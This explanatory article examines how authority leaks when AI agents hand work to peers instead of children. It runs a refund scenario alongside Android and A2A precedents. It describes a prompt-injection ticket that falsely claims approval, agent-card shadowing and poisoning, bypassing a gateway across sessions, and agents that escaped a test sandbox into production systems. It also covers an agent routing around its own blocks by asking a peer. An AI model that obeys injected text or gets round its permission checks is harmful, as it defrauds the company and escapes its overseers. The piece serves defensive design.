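# Handoffs between peer AI agents and the limits of parent-child controls

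## What is a handoff between peer agents, and how does it differ from starting a child agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that search a database, edit a file, send an email or move money. A handoff is the transfer of a task, a request or control of a conversation from one agent to another. Often, a parent agent starts a child agent to do part of its job. The parent, or the system acting for it, limits what the child can access, checks its results and can stop it. Other handoffs are between peer agents, neither of which started the other or sets the other's permissions.

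Developers designed many of the controls for groups of agents around a parent handing work to a child agent it started. A peer agent already has its own permissions, and it uses those when another agent asks it for something.

### What an agent may do, and who decides

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues describe the loop inside an agent in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Ordinary software gives the model its instructions, a description of the tools and any earlier results. The model's output selects a tool, the software calls it and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model or the software ends it. The tool may itself be another agent.

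The software presents a credential, such as a key or a short-lived signed token, to call a tool that guards anything of value. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must not have any access to credentials, so that nobody can trick it into revealing them. This keeps the credentials secret, but the model still chooses which calls the software makes with them, so someone who can steer the model can misuse a credential without stealing it. The usual way to steer a model is prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Emails, web pages, documents and support tickets can all contain such text.

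Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that knowing which agent sent a request does not show that the agent may take this action, for this person, as part of this task. They treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that another part of the system must allow or refuse.

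In this example, a company has three agents. Support agent A may read tickets and post notes on them. Its child, C, may only read tickets. Payments agent B belongs to another team and may issue refunds of up to EUR 500.

B's refund right is a standing permission, meaning access that an agent holds continuously, whatever task it is doing and whoever asked. Task-bound authority would look quite different: one refund of EUR 400, on one order, under a grant that lapses when the ticket closes. Surapani and colleagues think standing permissions suit agents badly, since an agent does not know beforehand which tools a task will need and people therefore grant too much. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes a softer line. It accepts standing permissions for routine, reversible work and asks for permissions that adapt to risk in fields such as healthcare. (A EUR 400 refund could plausibly fall on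 either side.)

Companies mostly have standing permissions. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, a project that builds open identity software for agents, administrators can already write rules naming the tools an agent may call, and the system rechecks those rules at each call. A way to tie a permission to one task is still being designed.

### The controls on a child agent

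A child starts with nothing, so whoever starts it can decide everything it gets. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a child inherits the parent's permission rules and most of its tools, and the person who defines the child can cut the tools down further with a list of allowed or forbidden ones. The manual page, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, adds that a child skips permission prompts only when the main conversation already does. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design, puts the rule more formally. Each delegation has a scope $S$ (the permitted actions), a budget $B$ and an expiry time $T$, and

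$$S_{child} \subseteq S_{parent}, \qquad B_{child} \le B_{parent}^{remaining}, \qquad T_{child} \le T_{parent}.$$

This is called attenuation, which means that authority can stay the same or shrink at each step but never grow. For example, A is allowed to post notes but gives C only read access. If an attacker takes over C through a malicious ticket, C still cannot post notes or pay anyone.

Working systems do not always satisfy the inequalities. Claude Code lets a child's definition connect it to tool servers that the main conversation cannot reach. *L3M* (2026), a design for a verifiable agent runtime, shows that even a direct child can exceed the first agent's recorded grant, because the child also gets its parent's own refs (pointers to stored work), which the grant does not list. The guarantee that holds is that every descendant stays within the first agent's recorded grant plus each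 ancestor's refs and mail.

By default, child agents in Claude Code can start children of their own, up to three layers deep, and 20 can run at once. At the bottom layer, the software withholds the tool for starting another agent, so the child has to do the work itself. These limits help keep a task from being split among more agents than anyone can follow, although Claude Code doesn't cap the total number a session may start. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a finer rule about which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent can be competent to use a permission and still be a poor judge of who else should have it.

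When a background child in Claude Code reaches an action that needs a person's consent, the prompt appears in the user's main session with the child's name on it. No message from any agent counts as the answer, so neither the child nor the parent can approve the action. If the user picks an answer that lasts beyond the single call, it applies to the whole session, so a permission the child asked for can also widen the parent's permissions. Frequent prompts are another weakness. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

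The child's report can itself be a hazard, because the child may have read unvetted pages, and text from those pages can end up in the report. Claude Code scans each final report before the parent reads it. The scan neutralizes text that imitates the system's own messages, flags mentions of certain permission settings, and adds a header stating that claims of approval in the report carry no authority from the user. It does not judge whether the content is malicious. In "auto mode", where a classifier reviews actions in place of many permission prompts, the classifier also examines the child's work and report before the parent gets them. These checks help prevent the parent from following instructions in the pages the child read, but they cannot undo actions the child has already taken.

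Finally, retiring (shutting down) an agent in *L3M* also retires its whole subtree. Reid and colleagues describe the failure this prevents, in which someone terminates a supervising agent but its children keep running unmonitored. They recommend a stop signal that passes down to every child, with a time limit on each agent's life in case the signal doesn't reach one.

### Three ways to hand work to a peer

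Among peer agents, authority can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues point out, so it doesn't have to follow a single delegation chain (the sequence of people and agents through which a request has passed). There may also be no agent above the others to check the outcome. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether limits on authority hold in groups of agents, compares a hierarchy with a peer network. In the hierarchy, workers report upward and cannot delegate, and only the top agent gives the final answer. In the peer network, any agent may hand off to any other, and once the first agent has involved a teammate, any of them may finish the job.

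The simplest handoff between peers is a direct message. Anthropic (2026) added direct messages to Claude Code in the first week of August. A session can message another of the same user's sessions, either at the user's request or on its own initiative, for example after changing something the other session depends on. The message contains only text, not the sender's history or files. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol carries requests between agents more generally, including agents at different companies.

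An agent can also transfer a whole conversation to another agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, gives the example of a customer support app with separate agents for order status, refunds and common questions. The transfer is presented to the model as a tool, named transfer_to_refund_agent. OpenAI explains that the receiving agent gets the entire conversation history unless the developer filters it. An unfiltered history includes everything the customer typed, along with any injected instructions. The same developer may well have configured both agents, but the sending agent does not control what the refund agent may do.

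The third form has no addressee. An agent leaves a comment, a file or a ticket, and another agent finds it and acts on it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of the list. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for the list while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. No agent exceeded its permissions, so the case is evidence only that a file in a shared folder can prompt other agents to act.

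This indirect form may be the one most companies already have. Based on talks with industry in 2026, Reid and colleagues report that organizations rarely connect agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that start their own worker agents. But agents serving different employees can still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

### One refund request, from A to B

Suppose a customer writes that the company charged her twice and asks for EUR 400 back. C reads the ticket and reports to A. A has no refund tool, so it messages B, asking it to refund EUR 400 on the order and saying that the duplicate charge is confirmed. B verifies that the message came from A, and the amount is under B's limit. The payment system checks B's credential, which is valid, and issues the refund.

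| Parent-child control | A starts C | A asks B for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions copied or narrowed at the start | A's side gives C reading rights only | Absent: B had its refund right before A wrote |
| Limits on further delegation | A's platform can stop C from starting agents | Absent: a message starts no new agent, so limits on depth and number do not count it |
| Approval by a person | C's prompt reaches A's user | Present only if the payments team requires it, and then the team's own staff see the prompt |
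| Review of the result | A's side checks C's report before A uses it | Absent: B pays before anyone on A's side sees a result |
| Shutdown of descendants | Stopping A stops C | Absent: B is not a descendant and keeps running |

B is still subject to controls. Its EUR 500 ceiling held, and its team could lower that ceiling at any time. But the checks covered only A's identity and B's permissions, not whether A is allowed to cause a refund. Perhaps it is, since many companies would want support to request refunds. No component records the answer, however, and Reid and colleagues note that a receiving agent tends to assume someone upstream has approved the request. If A lacks the authority, B is what security engineers call a confused deputy.

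Claude Code has a sensible safeguard for messages between sessions, but it would not catch this problem. Under Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging*, a message from another session cannot approve anything, and the receiving session still prompts its user if acting on the message needs a permission that the session lacks. If B ran under that rule, no prompt would appear, because B already has the permission that makes it worth asking. Task-bound authority would change the outcome, because the payment system would check for a grant covering this order from someone entitled to give it, and would find none.

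### An outsider's route and the agent's own

A's message to B can come about in two quite different ways. In one, the customer is a fraudster. In her ticket, she addresses a line to any AI that reads it, claiming that the payments team has approved EUR 480 and that support should pass the request on. C repeats the line in its report, A treats it as true, and B pays, even though the fraudster never had access to B.

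In the other scenario, nobody attacks anything. A's job is to clear the ticket queue. When it meets a ticket it cannot resolve without a refund, it looks through the agents it can reach, finds B and asks B for the refund. AGNTCY argues that an agent with a legitimate objective can find an illegitimate path to it unaided, and cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents told to solve a security benchmark exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment. Looking for anything that would help, they then reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents had to break in, whereas A only has to ask, so the case supports the point about motive better than the point about permissions.

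To prevent this second route, Anthropic instructs Claude never to ask another session for an action that its own session has blocked or would block, and to take the matter back to the user instead. This works only if the model follows the instruction. Prompt injection filters do not help either, because the ticket contains no malicious text. B may receive the same words from the same authenticated sender in both cases.

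## Why can agents that each stay within their permissions exceed them together?

In the refund example, both agents stayed within their permissions, yet A caused a payment that it was not permitted to make. A short calculation shows how far any group of agents can exceed its members' individual permissions in this way.

Let $P(a)$ be the set of things agent $a$ may do with its own permissions. Draw an arrow from $a$ to $b$ if $a$ can send $b$ work, and call $b$ reachable from $a$ if some path of arrows leads from one to the other. (Every agent also counts as reachable from itself.) If every receiver complies with every request, the reach of $a$ is

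$$R(a) = \bigcup_{b \text{ reachable from } a} P(b).$$

A parent whose only arrows lead to its children cannot cause anything through them that it couldn't do alone, however many it starts. Attenuation gives $P(child) \subseteq P(parent)$ at every level, so $R(a) = P(a)$. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of delegating agents, limits the authority that an agent receives through a path to at most the intersection of the scopes on all its steps. This limit does not apply to a peer's standing permission, which did not come through the path. When $a$ and $b$ are peers, $P(b)$ need not be a subset of $P(a)$, so the union can grow with every agent on the path.

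A fourth agent, D, belongs to the customer records team. It is allowed to read customer records and change the bank account that receives a customer's refunds. B can message D because some refunds bounce after a customer closes their bank account.

| Agent | Own permissions | Can send work to | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Read tickets | Nobody | Read tickets |
| A | Read tickets, post notes | C and B | All five permissions in the group |
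| B | Issue refunds up to EUR 500 | D | Issue refunds, read customer records, change payout accounts |
| D | Read customer records, change payout accounts | Nobody | Read customer records, change payout accounts |

A holds two permissions but can reach five through other agents. It has no direct connection to D, and the support team may not know that D exists. When the payments team connected B to D, it extended A's reach to payout accounts without changing any agent's permissions. If D could also send work to A, for instance by opening a support ticket, the connections would form a loop and A, B and D would all have the same reach. The same happens across a whole network if any agent can message any other, so even the least trusted agent can reach everything the most trusted one can.

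C's short row somewhat understates the risk. C sends no work to other agents, but A reads C's report, and in the fraud case that report carried the fraudster's words to A. If reports also count as arrows, then C has the same reach as A, even though C is only permitted to read tickets.

This is a worst case because it assumes that every receiver complies. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish a program's permissions from its authority, meaning everything it can cause, including through other programs. If Alice has permission to read a password file and sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read the file but not the permission. They point out that permissions and connections alone can reliably rule an outcome out but can't confirm that it's possible. If changing payout accounts is outside an agent's reach, no series of messages along the arrows can bring it about.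 If it's within reach, whether the agent can actually cause the change depends on how B and D treat requests, and knowing more about their behavior gives a tighter bound.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers wanted its compiler to record usage statistics in the directory where the compiler was stored, so they gave it permission to write any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

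Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler cannot block output to other directories, because users have good reasons to send it there. It cannot block output to SYSX either, since somebody with legitimate access might want output there. A rule that protects only the billing file would not cover other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

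Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file without holding it.

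The compiler had an advantage over B because it received the user's authority along with the command. With the new system call, it could use that authority to open the user's file, and the attempt to open the billing file would fail. Unless A's message to B carries an attenuated credential, B can act only on the authority that the payments team gave it.

### Phone apps with someone else's permissions

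Smartphone apps are a closer precedent for peer agents. Android gives each app its own permissions, with the user's approval, and lets apps send each other messages. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) studies what happens when an app that has a permission performs a privileged task for an app that lacks it. The paper classes this as a special case of the confused deputy, one in which the deputy's authority comes from the user's consent.

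The researchers surveyed 872 apps: the 16 system apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it held a sensitive permission and had a public entry point that any caller could use and that could run in the background. By this definition, 320 apps, or 37 percent, were at risk. An at-risk app is not necessarily flawed, so they examined the system apps more closely, using a tool that traced paths through an app's code from a public entry point to a protected function. Of the 16 system apps, 11 were at risk, and the researchers used 15 vulnerabilities to build working attacks on 5 of them.

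An app with no permissions could, for example, switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off by sending the Settings app the same message that Settings' own buttons send. Another message made the Desk Clock ring and vibrate until the user killed it. The tool missed some kinds of path, so 15 is probably an undercount.

Few developers had guarded against this. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, only one checked its caller at run time to protect a background entry point. Felt and colleagues thought developers had little reason to add such checks, because the deputy itself is not harmed. This is only partly true for agents. The payments team loses money if B pays the wrong person, but the records team may never be affected if D changes the wrong payout account.

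Their remedy, IPC Inspection (IPC stands for inter-process communication), cuts a receiver's permissions to those it shares with the requester. When requester $r$ sends deputy $d$ a message at time $t$,

$$P_t(d) = P_{t-1}(d) \cap P_{t-1}(r).$$

The cuts accumulate along a chain, so an app gains nothing by going through an intermediary with more permissions. Where a permission has a monetary limit, the lower limit applies. The modified Android usually starts a separate copy of the app to handle the message and reduces only that copy's permissions, so that the cuts don't disable an app the user is working with. In tests, the modified Android stopped all the attacks the researchers had found.

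In the same year, *Quire* (Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, 2011) instead attached the chain of callers to each request. Suppose an app without location access requests the phone's location from a trusted map app. The map app passes the request to the location service with both apps' names on it, and the service refuses because one of the two lacks the permission. An app could add fake callers further back in the chain, but each added name can only reduce what the request may do. Quire also lets a receiver drop the chain and act on its own authority, so that it can deliberately do something its caller may not.

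### What the intersection rule costs

Applied to the refund request, the Android rule gives

$$P(A) \cap P(B) = \{\text{read tickets, post notes}\} \cap \{\text{issue refunds}\} = \varnothing.$$

B can do nothing for A. The fraudster's request for EUR 480 fails, and so does the request for the customer who really did pay twice. The payments team built B so that other agents would not need refund rights, but under this rule only agents that already have those rights can use it. To restore the service, someone would have to give A the refund permission, and a malicious ticket could then get a refund through A without involving B.

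Felt and colleagues found the same problem on phones. An app called Beer Cloud, which finds bars serving a particular beer, relied on a separate barcode scanner to identify the beer. Under the rule, Beer Cloud would need permission to use the camera, although it never used the camera itself. Another app, which posted the user's recently played songs online, would need four more permissions to talk to the built-in music player, although the player did not use all four for that service. Of 20 randomly chosen apps, 11 deliberately offered services to other apps or used such services. The researchers still expected most apps to need few changes. They suggested asking the user to grant the missing permission for that one request, but did not build the prompt for Android. For a refund agent, the prompt would appear with every refund, often enough to wear reviewers down.

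The rule also ignores replies, a gap that matters more for agents than it did for phones. A requester keeps its permissions after hearing back from a less privileged app. Felt and colleagues judged attacks through replies uncommon, and without the exception Beer Cloud would have lost its location access as soon as the scanner answered. But C's report to A is a reply, and it contained the fraudster's claim. Extending the rule to replies would leave A with $P(A) \cap P(C)$, only the right to read tickets, so A could no longer post a note about the ticket it had asked C to read.

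The other gap is that an app can store a request and carry it out later, once it has its full permissions back. The researchers expected this to be rare, but agents commonly hand over work by leaving a comment or a ticket for another agent to find. Quire handles stored requests better because a receiver can save the chain of callers with the request.

Some recent designs limit an agent to the permissions it shares with a person, instead of those it shares with the sender. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses a resource it may access on behalf of a user who may not access it, and concludes that the agent should act with the user's permissions. An employee who isn't allowed to see everyone's salaries then can't get them through an agent that can open the HR database. This works well for an assistant that fetches documents for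 its own user, but not for refunds, since neither the customer nor the support staff may issue one.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires that an agent be working within an approved scope and that a chain of delegation lead to it from a person who has access to the resource. If a payments manager has delegated refunds to B, then B appears to pass this test no matter who wrote to it. Whether a refund goes through therefore depends on whose permissions are checked, since the customer's would block every refund and the manager's would allow every one. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents that inherit a person's full authority have too much, while agents restricted to their own identities may be unable to finish the job.

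### A narrow operation with its own checks

Comparing permissions cannot distinguish the honest refund from the fraudulent one, because A and B have the same permissions in both. The payment records differ, and the payments team can use them by offering A a single operation, say refund_duplicate_charge, that accepts only an order number. Ordinary code behind it looks up the order, confirms that the company charged the card twice, checks that nobody has refunded the second charge, and returns that charge to the same card. The amount and the destination come from the records, so it no longer matters whether A says the duplicate is confirmed.

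The honest customer gets her EUR 400, and the fraudster gets nothing because her order shows only one charge. A still has no general right to issue refunds, and its reach falls from five permissions to three: it can read tickets, post notes and have verified duplicate charges returned. D is no longer involved because the operation never sends it any work. This is the tighter bound Miller and Shapiro had in mind. They argue that programs can be written to limit the authority they give to others, and that an analysis that treats every program as hostile overlooks this.

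The phone studies contain good and bad examples. The barcode scanner asked the user before it did anything privileged, so Felt and colleagues found that their rule added no security there. Dietz and colleagues built a demonstration payment app, PayBuddy, on top of Quire. Another app sends PayBuddy a signed purchase order, and PayBuddy shows the user the price and the requesting app's name. It passes the order to the payment server only if the user agrees. The requesting app never gets the user's payment credentials, and the signature prevents PayBuddy from altering the order. The Settings app had a very narrow operation, a switch for Wi-Fi, but it didn't check which app was making the request.

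This takes work, and somebody has to foresee what callers will need. Payment records can show a duplicate charge but not that a parcel arrived broken, so refunds for damage need some other evidence or a person's decision. The check may also be wrong. Felt and colleagues list incorrectly written limits among the ways permission re-delegation happens.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Suppose instead that B still takes general requests. A passes on a ticket in which the customer says her card is closed and gives a new bank account. B asks D to update the payout account, which D may do, and then issues a refund of EUR 480, which B may do. The company has now paid a stranger, and each team's log contains one permitted action. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that security researchers call it collusion when two Android apps combine their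 permissions to do what neither could do alone, as B and D did here without intending to.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) explains that the usual checks miss such combinations because they evaluate each request separately, without regard to what the agent has already done. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can therefore email a confidential document to an outsider without failing any check.

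Muruaga's remedy adds a list of forbidden pairs of actions to an agent's permissions. A gateway outside the model keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a pair. Longer forbidden sequences cover indirect routes, such as copying a document into an internal file and then sending that file. When one agent delegates to another, the second can take only the actions permitted to both, $T_1 \cap T_2$, and is bound by both lists of forbidden pairs, $X_1 \cup X_2$, so an agent further down the chain cannot remove a restriction.

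Muruaga tested the gateway on InjecAgent, a public set of prompt injection attacks. All 544 data theft attacks succeeded without a defense, and none did with the complete list. Removing one pair from the list let 39.9 percent succeed, so the protection depends on the list being complete. Of 510 attacks that do direct harm, 60.4 percent still succeeded against the gateway, because many of them need only a single permitted action.

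In a second test, on a benchmark called AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have resisted. Data theft, which had succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases depending on the setting, fell to zero. The completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when the test simulated a person who approved high-impact actions. Since all of this ran on synthetic benchmarks, it is stronger evidence that the logic works than of what a company would experience.

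For peers, the main weakness is that the history covers only one session. Muruaga confirmed that an attack can get past the gateway by reading a document in one session and sending it in another. Peers that belong to different teams are likely to have separate histories from the start, with the refund in B's and the account change in D's. Treating A's request as a delegation would put both actions in one history, but it would also limit B to actions that A is also permitted to take, so B would again be unable to issue any refund.

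*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) draws the same contrast in more general terms. A monitor of a single agent has all the relevant information and must work out what it adds up to, while with several agents, each monitor may have only part of that information. A monitor with access to every agent's context would reduce the problem to the easier single-agent case, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safeguards.

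The underlying logic fits in a few lines. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, takes two capabilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ that together enable a forbidden result $f$, although neither is sufficient alone:

$$\{u_1, u_2\} \longrightarrow f.$$

An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ is safe, but two agents that have one each can reach $f$ together. In the refund case, $u_1$ is changing a payout account, $u_2$ is issuing a refund and $f$ is paying a stranger. Spera admits that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied this kind of escalation for decades. In practice, it means that testing each agent on its own guarantees nothing about the group. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), gives an example from a telecom company's customer service, where a billing agent and a payment agent are each safe alone but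 reach a forbidden capability together.

The reach calculation has a gap here too. $R(A)$ is a list of permissions, and a reviewer could approve all five entries without noticing the theft. To find it, the reviewer must add whatever the entries enable in combination, then whatever those additions enable, and so on until nothing new appears. Spera proves that this can be computed efficiently if someone has written down the combinations. Such combinations are common in ordinary work. Of 900 records of tasks that used several tools, 42.6 percent contained a step that depended on more than one earlier result, though Spera's figure does not measure how many of those combinations were dangerous.

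### Is a peer just another service?

An engineer might ask why B needs more than the controls companies have used for decades on services that call one another. Each service authenticates its callers, and a policy lists which operations each caller may use.

If B offers only refund_duplicate_charge, it doesn't. The payments team adds a rule that lets A call the operation, and ordinary code checks the order. It matters little that a language model chose the order number, because a wrong number fails the check. Several of the failures above, including the Settings app's, came from leaving out this kind of routine authorization.

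A service's policy refers to named operations, but if B accepts free text, a caller can send a message like "please sort out this customer's refund" that names none. B's model picks the operation after the caller has been checked, and it can pick any operation B is allowed to perform. Permission to message B is therefore close to permission to request anything within B's reach, including changes to payout accounts through D.

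Free text also makes the bad paths harder to find. Felt and colleagues could trace an app's code from an entry point to a protected function, and a developer could then close that path. An agent that reads free text has a possible path from its inbox to every one of its tools, and the model's output determines which path a message takes.

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies another difference between agents and phone apps. An app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs in advance. Users give agents tasks in everyday language and may change them along the way, so the right permissions change too. The paper argues for enforcing the policy outside the model, but acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that the policy captures what the user meant.

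A request can also change as agents pass it along. A conventional service passes on an order number unchanged, whereas agents tend to summarize. Surapani and colleagues describe chains in which each agent gives the next a partial account of the task, until the final tool call carries a credential for the calling software but nothing that identifies the user. In the refund example, "the customer says she was charged twice" became "the duplicate charge is confirmed" by the time it reached B. Checking the payment records would catch that error, but a model that reads only A's message has nothing to compare it with.

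A company may well end up with both kinds of access. If the payments team adds the narrow operation but leaves B's inbox open to A, A's reach returns to five permissions, because A can message B to ask for anything the operation doesn't allow.

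## What do frameworks and protocols check when work changes hands?

If the payments team leaves B's inbox open, any check on A's request has to come from B or from the software that carries the request. When one company builds both agents into a single program, that software is usually a framework, a library that runs the agents and moves work between them. When the agents run on separate servers, the software follows a protocol, which sets the format of their messages and some rules for handling them.

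### Handoffs inside one application

The Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, lets one agent use another in two ways. In the first, a manager calls a specialist as a tool for a bounded job, such as a summary, and writes the final answer itself. In the second, a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation and answers the user. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* tells developers to choose based on which agent should own the final answer. The choice also affects which safety checks run.

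The SDK calls its automatic checks guardrails. An input guardrail checks what the user sent, an output guardrail checks the final answer, and a tool guardrail checks the arguments and results of calls to one tool. A guardrail can be ordinary code or a cheap model, and it can stop the run. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* still stated that input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output.

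Suppose the company builds A and B with this SDK, and the payments team gives B an input guardrail that rejects any request citing an approval nobody can trace. The team tests B alone, and the guardrail works because B is the first agent in the test. In production, the customer writes to A, A hands the conversation to B, and B's guardrail doesn't run. A's guardrail does run, but the support team wrote it for support questions. If the application then starts the customer's next turn with B, only B's guardrail runs.

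OpenAI's *Guardrails*, from the SDK's JavaScript manual, explains that the rule exists because input guardrails are meant for user input. Developers attach them to individual agents only because different agents need different ones. This makes sense if all the untrusted text arrives at the start. But if A receives the instruction "handle the next ticket" and fetches the ticket with a tool, the input guardrail checks the instruction but not the ticket.

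By default, an input guardrail runs alongside the agent to save time, and the Python edition of *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the guardrail stops it. Developers can make the agent wait instead. An output guardrail always runs after the agent has finished, so it could hold back B's message to the customer but not the refund.

Tool guardrails don't depend on an agent's place in the chain, and OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A guardrail on B's refund tool could check the payment records before every refund, whoever asked for it. The SDK presents a handoff to the model as a tool but runs it through separate code that skips tool guardrails. The guardrails also don't run on OpenAI's hosted tools or on the built-in tools for running shell commands or controlling a computer.

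A developer can restrict the handoff by attaching a function that decides at run time whether it is available. The SDK can also require the sending model to fill in a short form when it hands over. In OpenAI's example, an escalation agent receives a reason, which the developer can log. But the sending model writes that reason itself, so a log entry reading "duplicate charge confirmed" would be no better evidence than A's message was.

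If a developer marks a tool as needing human approval, the run pauses before the tool executes, even when the call comes after a handoff or from a nested agent. The SDK gives the application the pending action and a saved state. The application then approves or rejects the action and resumes the same run, possibly days later. OpenAI lets the application assign this decision to a person or a policy. Of the SDK's controls, this one and the tool guardrail suit handoffs best, because both attach to the action.

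Claude Code has the opposite default for history. According to Anthropic, a child agent starts with a fresh conversation unless it is a fork (a copy of the current one), and it returns only its final message to the parent. A short history leaves fewer places where an injected instruction could go unnoticed, but it also gives the parent less to check. If C reports that the duplicate charge is confirmed, A cannot see whether C looked at a payment record or only at the customer's claim.

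Permission rules reach child agents more reliably than written instructions do. Anthropic's built-in child agents all get the parent's permission rules, but two of them, Explore and Plan, start without the CLAUDE.md files where users write standing instructions for a project. Developers can also leave these files out for their own child agents. For example, a ban on touching the billing folder reaches every built-in child if it is a permission rule, but may not if it is only an instruction in CLAUDE.md. This matters little for Explore, which can only read.

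Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, which fall somewhere between children and peers. One session leads, assigns tasks and combines the results, but the sessions also share tasks and exchange messages. The feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic lists shutdown among the feature's known limitations, which matters because the ability to stop its helpers is one of the main things that separates a parent from a peer.

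| | Handoff in the Agents SDK | Child agent in Claude Code | Message between Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The receiving agent's own tools | The parent's rules, usually with fewer tools | The receiving session's own |
| History the receiver gets | The whole conversation, unless a developer filters it | None, unless the child is a fork | The text of the message |
| Check that depends on the sender | The receiver's input guardrails do not run | The parent's rules limit the child | The message cannot count as an approval |
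| Human approval | Runs for tools that need it | Appears in the parent's session | Appears if the receiving session lacks a permission |

In the first and third columns, the receiver acts with its own permissions, and no built-in check verifies that the sender was entitled to cause the action. A developer can add such a check inside one application, because the same program holds both agents and their tools. If the agents run on separate servers, the two sides have to agree on how to do it.

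### An agent card and its signature

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is the main attempt at such an agreement. It is meant for agents that work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026. The Linux Foundation oversees the protocol within its Agentic AI Foundation. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that people debate breaking changes there in published technical steering meetings.

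Suppose A and B now run on separate servers and use A2A. To start, A needs B's agent card, a file that lists B's name, address, skills and the kinds of credential it accepts. Every A2A server must provide one, and clients find it at a standard web address, in a catalog or in their own configuration. There is no standard catalog, and a skill is described only by a name, a description, tags and examples. Ghumare points out that a model or the developer's own routing table must therefore choose the agent for a task.

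Ghumare describes two attacks that exploit this, both identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so A might send a customer's details to a stranger posing as B. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or example prompts, and they enter A's context when A reads the card.

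A provider can sign a card so that clients can detect a changed address. To do this, the provider removes the signature field and default values and puts the rest into a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare whitespace, so that any two programs turn the same card into the same bytes. The provider signs those bytes with its private key. A client rebuilds the bytes from the card it received and checks the signature with the provider's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the address.

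Signing is optional, and the specification recommends but doesn't require that clients verify signatures. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature shows the card is intact, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. A client can use a store of keys it already trusts or download the key from an address in the signature's header. If the client downloads the key, a forger could sign a false card with their own key and give an address they control, and the signature would be valid. Clients that download keys therefore need another way to confirm that the key belongs to the payments team.

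A signature does not make the card's text safe either, because a dishonest provider can sign a card full of injected instructions. AGNTCY's agent badges wrap a card in a credential that outsiders can verify, but AGNTCY notes that a badge establishes where the card came from and that trusting its issuer is a separate policy decision.

All of these checks protect A from an agent posing as B. In the refund example, A reached the real B, and the danger was that B would pay the refund only because A said to.

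### The credential that A presents

A obtains a credential outside the protocol and sends it with every request. B must authenticate every request and run an authorization check on every operation. Under the specification, B may list only the tasks that A is allowed to see, and it has to check A's access before any database query that could reveal a hidden task. B returns the same error for a task that doesn't exist and one that A may not see. As Ghumare explains, different errors would let a caller discover other people's tasks by guessing their identifiers.

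These rules determine only who may view or cancel a task. The A2A specification lets whoever builds B decide what B may do at A's request. That decision can depend on the skill requested, the actions attempted, data policies and OAuth scopes (labels in an access token for broad kinds of access). One payments team could let A request only refunds of duplicate charges, while another could accept any request from any authenticated caller, and both would comply with A2A.

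Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires a caller to have one of two OAuth scopes to receive updates on a task. Neither scope identifies a particular task, and one is for the whole Google Cloud platform. Google may apply further checks.

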